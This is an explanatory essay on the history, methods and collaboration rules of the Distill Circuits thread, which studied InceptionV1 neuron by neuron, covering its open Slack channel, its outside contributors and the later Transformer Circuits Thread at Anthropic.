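# The Distill Circuits thread and its open Slack channel as a model for shared interpretability research

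## What the Circuits thread was and how its open channel worked

The Circuits thread was a series of nine short articles about the inner workings of a single image-recognition network, InceptionV1. A team based mainly at the AI company OpenAI published them in Distill, an online journal, between March 2020 and April 2021. The articles are about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. In a talk on the different meanings of that term, Wiegreffe (2024) traced its first use to March 2020, the month the thread began. The team also tried to do the research openly. They coordinated it through #circuits, a channel in Distill's Slack chat workspace that anyone could join, and asked strangers to help.

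Distill was about three years old by then. Carter and Olah (2017), writing in *Distill* from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, announced the journal with partners including OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. Its articles were web pages, often with interactive diagrams, and its founders, Shan Carter and Chris Olah, wanted such work to earn the same academic credit as a conventional paper. Both later moved to OpenAI, where Olah led interpretability research and belonged to a group called the Clarity team. They wrote the thread's first article with four others, which is relevant to the rules described below.

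### Reading a network neuron by neuron

That first article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 10 March 2020), proposed studying individual neurons and even individual connections, much as biologists turned to cells once they had microscopes. Most interpretability research, in its authors' view, looks instead for a simple explanation of everything a network does. On the thread's home page, Distill asked what would happen if people simply went through InceptionV1 one neuron at a time, trying to understand each one and its connections. Researchers disagreed about whether this could work at all. Some thought it almost trivial that certain neurons track meaningful things, while others thought that earlier reports of such neurons were mistaken.

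A neuron in this sense is a small unit of arithmetic. It takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$a_j = \max\left(0,\ b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the output, or activation, of neuron $i$ in the earlier layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from that neuron to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant. Training sets the weights and constants automatically. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Because InceptionV1 processes images, the weight between two neurons is often a small grid, such as five by five. Each entry shows whether the earlier neuron excites or inhibits the later one when it fires at that position in a patch of the image.

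A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve, that a neuron or a combination of neurons responds to. A circuit is a group of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a computation. If the vectors $u$ and $v$ describe two combinations of neurons in adjacent layers, and $W$ is the matrix of weights between those layers, the connection between the combinations has strength $uWv^T$.

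OpenAI used a small circuit that detects cars to illustrate the sort of claim one researcher might make to another. The claim is that neuron 447 in layer 4c is a car detector, which combines a wheel detector (neuron 373 in layer 4b) with a window detector (neuron 237, also in layer 4b). Olah and colleagues described the car neuron as responding to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. Someone who knows what the two earlier neurons detect can therefore read from the weights roughly how the circuit detects a car.

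Much of the evidence that neuron 373 detects wheels came from feature visualization, a technique that produces an image to make a chosen neuron respond strongly. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) started from random noise, calculated how changes to the image would raise the neuron's activation, adjusted the image and repeated these steps. Done naively, this produces an image full of fine-grained noise that strongly activates the neuron but resembles nothing in a photograph. One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after such changes build up.

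Unlike a photograph, an optimised image contains only what raised the neuron's activation. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described a neuron that fires for pictures of dogs. The photographs alone cannot settle whether it detects heads, snouts or a fur texture found only on heads. The optimised image contained eyes, snout and fur in the right arrangement, which suggested that it detects heads. A single optimised image can still mislead. For another neuron, *Feature Visualization* shows an image that suggests the top of a dog's head, but a more varied set of images, some without eyes, made fur texture the better explanation. One of the photographs that activated this neuron was of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

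Olah and colleagues knew from the start that the plan had a weakness. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, they pointed out, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. In the layer after InceptionV1's car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a neuron just for cars. The team called this superposition. They suspected that it saves neurons, and that it works because cars and dogs seldom appear together.

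The answer to the thread's question was at best a partial yes. While the project was running, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with around 80% coverage in the early layers. The rest remained difficult to understand. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes uninterpretable polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original project. It revisits the same network using sparse autoencoders, a newer technique for finding features that are spread across many neurons.

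### Why a group could share the work

Ten thousand neurons are too many for one person to study carefully, but Distill judged that a group could do it. Many of the neurons belong to families whose members detect the same thing in different orientations or colours. Curve detectors are one such family, and together they cover the full circle of orientations. High-low frequency detectors are another. They respond where fine detail on one side of a patch meets smooth texture on the other, which often happens at the edge of an object against a blurred background. These families made the work easier to divide, because a contributor could study just one. The thread's second article gave contributors a rough guide by sorting the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into groups.

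The methods also transferred from one family to the next. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that curve detectors really detect curves, and noted that none of the seven was specific to curves:

- feature visualization produces curves;
- the photographs that excite the neurons most contain curves;
- artificial images of curves excite them as expected;
- when someone rotates an image, one detector gradually stops firing and its neighbour starts;
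- the incoming weights amount to a recognisable method for detecting curves;
- later neurons use the output for things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals;
- a version with weights set by hand behaves much like the original.

Claims about a circuit are easier for an outsider to check than claims about a whole network, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what editing it will do. In one such test, Olah reported, the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right.

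Short articles suited work divided in this way. A paper about one small family of neurons would have been an odd submission to a machine learning conference, but short papers on single circuits or small families of neurons were the norm in the thread. Distill's editors had already said two years earlier that they hoped to publish more short pieces on narrow topics, and that they worried the journal's high standards gave authors a reason to hold back early results until they were mature (Distill, 2018).

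The pieces were never fully separable, though. Olah described reverse engineering as two steps, understanding the neurons and then understanding the weights between them, and the weights mean little unless the neurons at both ends are understood. Anyone explaining how a family of neurons works had to rely on somebody's interpretation of the layer below. Contributors in different places needed to look at the same neurons and the same pictures of them, and much of the value of the project's shared tools came from making this possible.

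The older of these tools was Lucid, an open-source library for feature visualization. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) released it from Google in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, with notebooks that ran in a web browser, so readers could reproduce the published images with a click, without installing anything. Lucid had its own channel in the same Slack workspace. Interpretability needs comparatively little computing power, which made it a plausible field for people without a company's resources. But making images for every neuron in a set of networks can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, as OpenAI acknowledged, and few volunteers would have wanted to pay for that.

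In April 2020, a month after the thread opened, OpenAI published visualizations of every neuron in the significant layers of eight vision models (nine, according to another line of the same announcement), including InceptionV1, on its website Microscope. Each neuron had its own link. OpenAI said this cut the time needed to explore a neuron from minutes to seconds, and that the quick feedback had been essential to the team's discovery of unexpected features such as the high-low frequency detectors. The links also identified neurons unambiguously. At least five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation, so two researchers at different institutions could discuss "neuron 447" and mean different neurons. A reader who doubted the car detector could use the links to inspect all three of its neurons at once.

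The Next Web (2020) quoted Microscope's description of its main value, "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing models over the long term. Cai (2020) reported in *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* that OpenAI invited users who found something interesting to share it in the Distill Slack. To study the connections between neurons, researchers had the Weight Explorer, a separate and rougher tool that displays the weights between each neuron and those in the layers before and after it. *200 COP in MI*, a later list of research problems, recommends it alongside Microscope.

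### Who could join and who decided

Near its beginning, *Zoom In* said that the research had only scratched the surface of one vision model and invited readers interested in its questions to join the Distill Slack. Anyone could sign up for the workspace and join #circuits without applying, and several hundred people eventually did. Those who wanted to contribute but did not know where to begin could ask in the channel, and Distill said that small projects might be available.

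People proposed ideas for articles in the channel. Authors with work already in the thread decided whether to include them, and if there was disagreement, an uninvolved editor decided. Distill did not say whose disagreement would count. If it meant a split among the existing authors, a proposer they all turned down had no appeal. The rules also included no acceptance criteria or time limit.

Anyone could join the discussion, but the existing authors controlled publication. At first these were the six people who wrote *Zoom In*, all of them at OpenAI. The wording allowed control to spread, since anyone whose article the group accepted became a "previous author" with a say over the next one. *Zoom In* describes the thread both as a collection of "invited" articles, in its heading, and as the work of "an open scientific collaboration", in its closing note.

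Under Distill's ordinary procedure, by contrast, an author submitted a complete article, which could take more than 100 hours to prepare. An editor spent one to four weeks deciding whether it suited the journal, and outside reviewers then took another one to three months. Distill barred editors from handling their own papers. It instead appointed an acting editor at arm's length from the authors and named that person on publication. The thread gave up much of this separation so that people could publish faster and at an earlier stage. The people who judged proposals were also building the research programme, and two of them had founded the journal. The thread's rules mentioned only one independent check on what got in, which was the uninvolved editor.

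Distill planned to publish critical comments by experts in neighbouring fields between the articles, and it welcomed criticism of published articles from others. Readers could report mistakes on GitHub, the code-hosting site, without using the Slack channel. The licence let anyone reuse the text and diagrams with attribution.

Readers could cite a single article under its own authors' names or cite the whole thread, whose author list was to include "all participants" in alphabetical order and grow as the thread did. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) gives a practical reason for joint credit: much of the research came before the decision to split it into articles, so it was hard to separate who had contributed what to each paper. The thread's citation has only nine names, a small fraction of the people in the channel, so "participants" had a narrow meaning. The first seven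 names are in alphabetical order, but the last two, Egan and Lim, are not, probably because someone added them later.

Distill presented the thread format as an experiment. It described the format as a mix of Twitter thread, workshop and essay collection, and hoped it would let more people take part. It said threads might turn out to be a great format or a terrible one, and planned to try two before reconsidering. The journal did not say what result would count as success.

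## What outside participants contributed, article by article

In a 2020 talk about circuits at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, Olah said the #circuits channel had more than 300 members, about 20 active participants, and about 10 researchers from several institutions who were working on circuits projects. Olah did not say whether these counts included OpenAI's own team, so the number of active outsiders may have been lower. Olah also mentioned several unpublished drafts, some of which may have become later articles in the thread, but did not say who had written them.

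*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, January 2021) thanks people for conversations in the #circuits channel of the Distill Slack, "which at the time of publishing contains more than 600 people". "Which" could refer to the channel or the whole workspace, so it is unclear whether the channel's membership had doubled. The paper gives no new figure for active participants.

### Nine articles and their credits

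The thread opened with *Zoom In* and an overview of the first five layers of InceptionV1. Most of the later articles covered one family of neurons or one large-scale pattern. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found 15 of these detectors in one layer and traced them all to the same two groups of earlier neurons, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to smooth texture. Each detector arranges the two groups at a different angle. The team found similar detectors in three other networks, roughly a third of the way through each.

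Networks also learn rotated, mirrored, rescaled and recoloured copies of the same feature, with weights that change to match. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) catalogued these copies in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, then trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated versions. It classified images very badly, but it learned counterparts of several families they knew from InceptionV1, including curve and boundary detectors, and they counted this as a successful prediction.

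In *Weight Banding* (2021), Petrov, Voss and colleagues studied horizontal stripes in the weights of a network's last convolutional layer. Schubert had initially thought the stripes were a bug. When they rotated the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. When they removed a later step that averages each neuron's output over the whole image, the stripes disappeared from InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not from a third network, VGG19. They hypothesize that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that the averaging would otherwise destroy.

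Two of the other four articles are about curve detectors. Outside participants contributed most clearly to *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) and *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021).

Seven of the thread's nine listed authors came from OpenAI's team: Olah, Cammarata, Schubert, Goh, Petrov, Carter and Voss. The other two, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, did not. Schubert's and Carter's affiliations are slightly unclear. The equivariance article lists no affiliation for Schubert, and Olah's slides put Carter among "friends at other orgs" in the same year that *Zoom In* listed Carter's affiliation as OpenAI. The table counts both as part of the team because they had been in the founding group.

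| Article | Authors and affiliations | Outside help in the credits |
|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In*, March 2020 | Olah, Cammarata, Schubert, Goh, Petrov, Carter (all OpenAI) | Detailed feedback in #circuits from Sietzen, Bakhtiari and Flora Liu; advice from neuroscientists and others |
| Overview of early vision, 2020 | The same six | Comments from 11 people |
| Curve detectors, 2020 | The same six | Detailed feedback from nine people; Ménard on activation statistics |
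| *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*, December 2020 | Olah, Cammarata, Voss, Goh (OpenAI); Schubert (none listed) | Draft remarks from Tjeng and Filan; comments from Cohen and others; a browser fix by van Bodegom |
| *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, January 2021 | Schubert, Voss, Cammarata, Goh, Olah (OpenAI team) | Draft comments from Lin, Sietzen and Tjeng |
| *Curve Circuits*, January 2021 | Cammarata, Goh, Carter, Voss, Schubert, Olah (OpenAI team) | Detailed feedback from ten people |
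| *Visualizing Weights*, February 2021 | Voss, Cammarata, Goh, Petrov, Schubert, Olah (OpenAI team); Egan, Lim (outside) | PyTorch notebook by Egan and Lim; comments from Co, Iqbal, Tjeng, Filan and Sietzen |
| *Branch Specialization*, April 2021 | Voss, Goh, Cammarata, Petrov, Schubert, Olah (OpenAI team) | Draft remarks from Bäuerle, Egan, Mineault, Nolan and Tjeng; Mineault's comparison; comment by Nolan and Hawes; encouragement from Ménard |
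| *Weight Banding*, April 2021 | Petrov, Voss, Schubert, Cammarata, Goh, Olah (OpenAI team) | Draft remarks from Bäuerle, Egan, Mineault, Tjeng and Valdman |

OpenAI's team wrote eight of the nine articles without an outside co-author. The credits of all nine list outside help, nearly all of it comments. A few people did much of the commenting. Vincent Tjeng appears in the credits of seven articles, the third through the ninth, and Stefan Sietzen in five.

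Six articles thank the Slack channel itself, and together they link 11 named people to it: Sietzen, Bakhtiari, Flora Liu, Co, Iqbal, Tjeng, Bäuerle, Egan, Mineault, Nolan and Valdman. The true number is probably higher, because many of the other credits do not specify where a commenter met the team.

### The curve articles

The team planned one paper on curve detectors and later split it into three, covering how the neurons behave, how the network builds them, and how they compare across models. The third paper never appeared in the thread.

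Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly one curve detector had responded to each. When the detector fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve at the right angle. But it fired in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that made it fire weakly seemed to have no curve. When responses were weighted by strength, clear and imperfect curves still accounted for 55% of the detector's output. The team thought labelling errors explained part of the rest, since closer analysis revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

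For the second, Olah built a replacement with a small Python program that set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of artificial neurons across five layers, following the team's account of how the network gets from edges to lines to curves. Cammarata then expanded it for the article. The hand-made detectors responded much like the originals across different angles and curvatures, but coped less well with changes of colour and texture. The test is demanding because choosing a neuron's weights requires more than a vague idea of what it detects.

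According to the contribution statements, the OpenAI team did all of this work and the outsiders were reviewers. Nine people gave detailed feedback on the first article and ten on the second, including five who reviewed both. One outsider, Brice Ménard, contributed more than feedback, as the first person the team knew of to notice that the activations of many neurons follow an exponential distribution. Olah's slides also list Ménard among friends at other organisations, but the credits do not connect Ménard with the Slack channel.

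Understanding the curve family, which has ten neurons in the layer the team studied most closely, also took months instead of the week they had allowed. A volunteer studying one family in their spare time could have had the same experience. But the team thought anyone could learn the basics of a family almost at a glance from its images, so a newcomer could have quickly offered a plausible guess, though not an article of the kind the thread published.

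### The PyTorch notebook and Lucent

*Visualizing Weights* explains the methods behind the other articles. The team displayed each weight beside feature visualizations of the neurons at either end, which serve as their names. To study neurons two layers apart, they multiplied the weight matrices of the successive layers,

$$W_{\text{expanded}} = W_2 W_1,$$

and ignored the rule that sets negative totals to zero in between. This can mislead. A boundary detector responds when fine texture gives way to smooth texture in either direction. An earlier texture neuron excites it in one case and inhibits it in the other, so the two effects cancel in the product and the neurons look unconnected.

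Olah wrote the article and a notebook that runs the methods in TensorFlow, the software framework Lucid used. Voss converted the article to Distill's format, edited some of the text and improved the diagrams. Egan and Lim wrote the corresponding notebook for PyTorch, a competing framework, so that its users could apply the methods without translating the code. The credits list no other work by either on the article. Tjeng commented on seven articles and was never an author, so it seems that writing published code could earn authorship but reviewing did not.

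Lim had already translated much more than this. Lucent, Lim's adaptation of Lucid for PyTorch, dates from 9 May 2020 according to Ecosyste.ms' *Lucent* entry, two months after the thread opened. piwheels' *torch-lucent* page lists nine releases over the following year. In Lucent's documentation, the maintainers credit Tom Lieberum with its further development. The project's introduction directs users to #circuits but also describes Lucent as unaffiliated with OpenAI's Clarity team, "although we would love to be!" Lim clearly knew about the channel, but whether Lucent began there is unknown.

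Liv Gorton later used Lucent to return to the thread's best-studied neurons. The original team had noticed gaps in the curve family, angles at which no curve neuron in the layer responded strongly. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each set of activations $x$ as a sum of features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction (a particular mixture of neurons), and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. Training penalises using many features at once, which makes each one more likely to stand for something specific.

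Gorton found new curve features that filled several of the gaps. One neuron that responded to curves at two different angles split mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover feature that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the leftover feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the leftover was partly a flaw of the method. Gorton called the paper a very early report and presented examples rather than a systematic survey.

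Gorton also compared Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 with the original and found small differences in a layer that rescales neurons' outputs. These differences changed the network's behaviour significantly, so anyone who had used the faulty copy to check the thread's claims had been examining a somewhat different network. Lucent, which another outsider had written, had made Gorton's study easier. Gorton corrected the error for the study and submitted the fix to Lucent three years after the thread's last article.

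### Neuroscientists and branch specialization

Some networks split a layer into branches, groups of neurons that work in parallel and cannot use each other's results until the branches rejoin. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues found that related features tend to gather in the same branch. One early layer of InceptionV1 has 256 neurons, 32 of them in a branch that looks at patches of five by five positions. The layer contains nine detectors that distinguish black and white from colour, and all nine are in that branch. If the detectors were scattered at random, each would have a one in eight chance of landing there, so the chance for all nine would be roughly

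$$\left(\frac{32}{256}\right)^9 = \left(\frac{1}{8}\right)^9 \approx \frac{1}{134{,}000{,}000}.$$

The exact figure is smaller, about one in 400 million, because two detectors cannot occupy the same neuron. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related features are in a branch that has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons.

Chance is unlikely to explain the pattern, even allowing for the team having noticed it before calculating the odds. Patch size is a more plausible explanation, since these branches also look at larger patches than their neighbours do. The team replied that the large-patch branch collects colour detectors in one layer and curves in the other, even though the two layers contain fairly similar features. They also found a split between colour and black and white in the connections of networks whose first layers have no branches, which suggested to them that branches expose a division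 that would exist anyway.

Patrick Mineault, who read the draft in the channel, pointed out a parallel in V2, an area of the primate visual cortex. One kind of stripe in V2 responds to orientation or brightness, and another contains neurons selective for colour. The authors added the comparison to the article and credited Mineault, but it did not change the experiments. They were unsure how useful the connection was, and said they had no expertise in neuroscience, so they were unlikely to have found it alone.

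Matthew Nolan, a professor of neural circuits at the University of Edinburgh, also read the draft. He and Ian Hawes, a doctoral student there, then wrote a comment that appears at the end of the article. They were struck that specialisation emerged without any special rule for each branch. They wrote that many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism. If the networks are a good guide to the brain, the mechanisms that first separate its pathways may matter more.

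Nolan and Hawes also proposed experiments, such as disabling particular units in an artificial network to imitate the loss of specific neurons early in Alzheimer's disease. Distill had planned for comments like theirs, though their comment was more enthusiastic than critical. They noted major differences between brains and artificial networks but did not challenge the evidence for branch specialization.

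### The article that did not appear

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues singled out Sietzen as someone who had "run with many of these ideas" and looked forward to Sietzen's work in future thread articles, but Sietzen wrote none of the thread's nine articles.

Sietzen had been working on related tools before the thread began. *Interactive Feature Visualization in the Browser* (Sietzen and Waldner, 2019) presents a tool that lets people without programming skills adjust the settings of feature visualization and watch the image change. The tool was Sietzen's student project, *Web-Interface for neural network feature visualization* (2019), which was accepted for the 2019 workshop where Olah gave a keynote on the ideas behind *Zoom In*.

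In October 2021, six months after the thread's last article, *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presented a larger tool, Perturber. Users change a three-dimensional scene, for example by rotating a dog or removing its fur texture, and immediately see how InceptionV1's neurons respond. The neurons are sorted into ready-made groups, many of them taken from the thread. The researchers chose a dog as the main object partly because many of the circuits identified in the thread respond to dogs.

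Sietzen and colleagues tried Perturber with five machine learning researchers, three of whom were or became co-authors. Two of the five noticed that a network trained to resist deliberately misleading images seemed unusually sensitive to backgrounds. They then tested this on a different network, using photographs with misleading backgrounds. The resistant version classified 12.3% correctly and the standard version 22.3%, while random guessing would have got 11.1% right.

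An early participant in the channel led Perturber, a substantial study that built on the thread. It appeared in a computer graphics journal, so a count of the thread's articles leaves it out. Perturber may or may not be the work that *Zoom In* had announced.

### What the credits leave out

Author lists may be a poor measure of a chat channel's value, which could lie in quick criticism and encouragement. The credits partly support this. Tjeng and Daniel Filan found several badly explained passages in a draft of the equivariance article, and Smitty van Bodegom tracked down a fault that affected the article in some browsers. None of the three was an author. In *Zoom In*, the OpenAI team called the channel's open collaboration and feedback one of the privileges of working on circuits.

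But the outside advice that most shaped the research seems not to have come through #circuits. In 2019, the neuroscientist Brian Wandell pressed the team on tuning curves, which plot how a neuron's response changes as one property of the image varies, and on the importance of neuron families. Both became central to the curve articles. Nikita Obidin and Nick Barry introduced Cammarata to systems biology's idea of recurring circuit patterns, which later framed the work on equivariance. Ménard urged the team to look for larger structures, and branch specialization was one result. The authors thanked all four by name but did not link any of them to #circuits.

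The credits are also detailed enough that a large omission is unlikely. Authors who credited someone for a browser fix would probably have credited a volunteer for an experiment. They had less reason to record smaller effects, and often could not have known about them. Someone who learned the methods from the channel and used them elsewhere would not appear in any article's credits, nor would someone whose question led an author to drop a bad idea.

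## Why the thread stopped and what its authors built next

The thread's last two articles, *Branch Specialization* and *Weight Banding*, came out in April 2021. On 2 July Distill's editors put the journal on a one-year hiatus, which they said they might extend indefinitely. In December Anthropic, an AI company Olah had co-founded, launched a successor called the Transformer Circuits Thread.

The hiatus alone cannot explain why the Circuits thread ended. By July the thread had gone at least two months without a new article, and Distill (2021) exempted existing threads, which could "continue to add to their exploration". Nobody seems to have announced that the thread was over, and the third planned curve paper had still not appeared.

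### Who left, and when

Olah's departure from OpenAI is a likelier cause, though it did not stop the thread at once. In the 2021 podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, the 80,000 Hours host said that Olah had led OpenAI's interpretability team "until last December". Fortune (2026) also says his leadership ended in 2020. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". It did not name them, but a commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* reported that Olah had announced the same decision on Twitter.

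Five of the nine articles appeared after that December, and Olah was an author of all five. The team had probably started most of them earlier, since Olah had mentioned unpublished drafts in 2020.

The team had also begun to study a newer model. ML Anthology's *Distill 2021* lists all seven of the thread's OpenAI authors, plus Alec Radford, on *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which they published outside the thread in March 2021. The paper is about CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. One CLIP neuron responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". InceptionV1 had nothing so abstract. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the work would have been impossible without access to a state-of-the-art model.

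Carter was at Anthropic by April 2024. Cammarata, Goh, Petrov, Schubert and Voss do not seem to have said publicly when, or whether, they left OpenAI. The fate of the Slack workspace is also unknown. The editors did not mention it when they announced the hiatus, and nobody seems to have published an account of how long people kept using #circuits.

The thread most likely stopped because the people who had written nearly all of it moved on to other work and no outsider was in a position to take over. The thread's rules gave Egan and Lim a say over new articles because they had co-authored one, but no outsider had ever led an article.

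### What wore the editors out

Olah and Cammarata were two of the four people who drafted the hiatus announcement, so the journal and the thread depended on some of the same people's time. Several of the editors' reasons for stopping would apply equally to an open research channel.

The main reason was the work of helping authors. On some early articles, the editors spent more than 50 hours improving diagrams and prose, unpaid and on top of their jobs. In 2018 Distill had already estimated that this help took 20 to 80 hours per article, described its editors as "severely over-capacity" and changed its review process. Three years later the editors were giving less help, but reviews had become slower and several volunteers had burned out.

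The help also tended to come too late, because authors had settled the foundations of an article before they submitted it. The editors thought mentors should get involved early, work with people who shared their interests, and take on only as many as they could help properly. A channel like #circuits makes it easier to find those people and help them early, but it doesn't help mentors limit how many they take on. Hundreds of people can ask for help, and the thread had encouraged newcomers to ask for small projects. The editors also blamed their burnout partly on never having decided how much they owed to people who submitted work.

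Editors had to champion an author's work and then accept or reject it, which they found hard on both themselves and the author. The thread's authors had a version of this problem, because they could help someone develop an idea in the channel and then had to decide whether to publish it. But when their help amounted to co-authorship, they could become co-authors, whereas a journal editor who accepted that credit had to give up the role of independent judge.

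Other reasons concerned only the journal. After four years, the editors no longer believed that publishing interactive articles in a formal journal earned them more academic credit. They concluded that open-minded institutions valued good work wherever it appeared and that conservative ones remained unconvinced. Critics also saw it as a sign of corruption when the editors published their own articles in Distill, and the editors held back several that they thought readers would value. The Circuits thread was open to the same suspicion only because its authors included founders of Distill. A research group with a chat channel and its own website would not have had this problem.

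The editors now favoured self-publication for most papers, partly because they preferred informal review. They argued that authors who ask colleagues for comments want answers quickly, and that the colleagues are helping someone they know rather than deciding whether a paper gets published. Tjeng, Sietzen and others gave similar help with drafts in the Slack, which is a reason to keep such a channel even without a journal. The editors also warned that an article on one organisation's blog can seem to belong to that organisation, which may make outsiders less comfortable collaborating. They recommended standalone websites instead, which some researchers already used.

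### The second thread

Distill ran one other thread, on self-organising systems, with the same rules and its own open channel, #selforg. The thread covered neural cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that each update repeatedly according to their neighbours, using a rule supplied by a small neural network. In the first article, the authors trained a grid to grow an image from a single cell and repair damage to it. In the second, cells arranged in the shape of a handwritten digit jointly identified the digit. The third, *Self-Organising Textures* (2021), was about growing patterns, including some that strongly excited neurons in a vision network.

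This group spanned institutions from the start. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, emailed Alexander Mordvintsev at Google after Mordvintsev's psychedelic "deep dream" images became famous, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). They developed the idea with two more Google researchers, Ettore Randazzo and Eyvind Niklasson. Levin was the sort of outside expert that the open Slack channel might have attracted, but this collaboration began with a private email.

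The channel added few authors, if any. *Thread* (2020), the project's home page, names only these four and Sam Greydanus as participants. ML Anthology's *Distill 2020* lists Greydanus only on the article about digits. Greydanus also had ties to the journal, and later helped draft its hiatus announcement. The original four wrote another paper on cellular automata for Distill in 2021. By this measure, the Circuits thread did slightly better, with two outside authors out of nine, but the numbers are very small.

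When Distill announced its hiatus, it called the work on self-organising systems an "ongoing collaboration" but did not say whether the thread format had worked, although both trial threads had run for months by then.

### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* applied the approach to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. On the thread's home page, the team wrote that they would previously have submitted such work to Distill, but were building their own website because of its hiatus. The site's address is separate from the company's, much as Distill's editors had recommended. The first material, in December 2021, included a long paper on toy models, informal video talks, and exercises for learning to reason about networks.

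The team kept the interactive articles and the habit of sharing early results. Since May 2023 they have also published *Circuits Updates*, collections of short notes, some on points they never expect to turn into a paper. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* relays a feed with 19 of these collections up to June 2026. For 2025 alone, the feed has more than twice as many entries of all kinds as the Circuits thread had articles, though many of the entries are brief.

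Some of the notes return to the original thread's method of reading circuits directly from the weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows how this can go wrong. The researchers trained a transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated how strongly each piece of input text directly promoted each possible next piece. The strongest connection from "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection only ever made the predictions worse, and the researchers attribute it to superposition. Some large weights were informative, though. A feature that responded to Chinese text had its largest weights on characters that were likely to come next. When the researchers ranked all the connections by their effect on the model's predictions, they could remove the bottom 70% with almost no loss of accuracy.

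An outsider could plausibly repeat an experiment on a model that small. But much of the thread's recent work is about Claude, Anthropic's own family of models, whose weights are not public. In 2026 the team published studies on how representations of emotions influence Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on a method for training Claude to translate its internal states into ordinary language. A reader who doubts a claim about a particular feature in Claude cannot inspect that feature the way readers of *Zoom In* could inspect the car detector. Outsiders can test the methods on other models. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire did this with GPT-2, a small public model, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. A successful replication makes the method more credible but does not test the specific findings about Claude.

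In 2021 the team released PySvelte, code for building interactive diagrams, but published only a description of Garcon, its system for studying large models. Circuit-tracing tools became public later.

Joining the work also became more formal. The home page has no invitation to a chat channel and no procedure for proposing articles, although the team wrote that they might add "even collaborations with other institutions". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah, Carter and three colleagues invited readers to apply for jobs instead. They put the team at 17 people, ten of whom Anthropic had hired in 2023, and estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. By that estimate, Anthropic employed about a third of the field, and its paid team was nearly as large as the community of about 20 active participants Olah had counted in #circuits.

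Researchers outside Anthropic's interpretability team have other ways to contribute. The June 2026 *Circuits Updates* include a note that came from the company's fellowship programme and was edited by a member of the team. The team has also reviewed outside research, as in April 2024, when it summarised work by Marks and colleagues, who had traced circuits in a public language model with 70 million parameters. This reversed the arrangement at Distill, where outsiders commented on the Circuits articles.

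### The case for working inside a company

Olah's main argument to 80,000 Hours was that large models behave differently from small ones, so safety researchers need to study the largest. For instance, some large language models gave wrong answers to questions even when they demonstrably had the right answer. Nobody could have found this problem in smaller models, which struggled to produce anything coherent. Olah estimated that researchers who waited for other people's models would be one to three years behind. Even a safety team at a company training such models might lag six months to a year if it did not work closely with the people training them. The gap was growing for academic laboratories, many of which Olah guessed had only a couple of graphics processors.

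Olah also thought researchers needed more than access to a model, because ordinary research software fails on networks that large. Anthropic, which then had 17 employees, was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its computing cluster. Its researchers had to keep the cluster running themselves, and Olah thought an experienced engineer would save them more than an hour for every hour worked. Volunteers in a Slack channel could hardly have provided this computing power and engineering support. The largest circuit Olah's team had studied carefully had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

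Olah was recruiting for Anthropic in the same interview, and so had an interest in making the case. But Olah also gave the best argument against it, which is that interpretability does not require everyone to train models. A few organisations could train them and many people could study them, as physicists share expensive instruments such as CERN's. Olah said the difficulty was giving everyone access responsibly. OpenAI could do this with InceptionV1, which was small, already public and of little commercial value by 2020.

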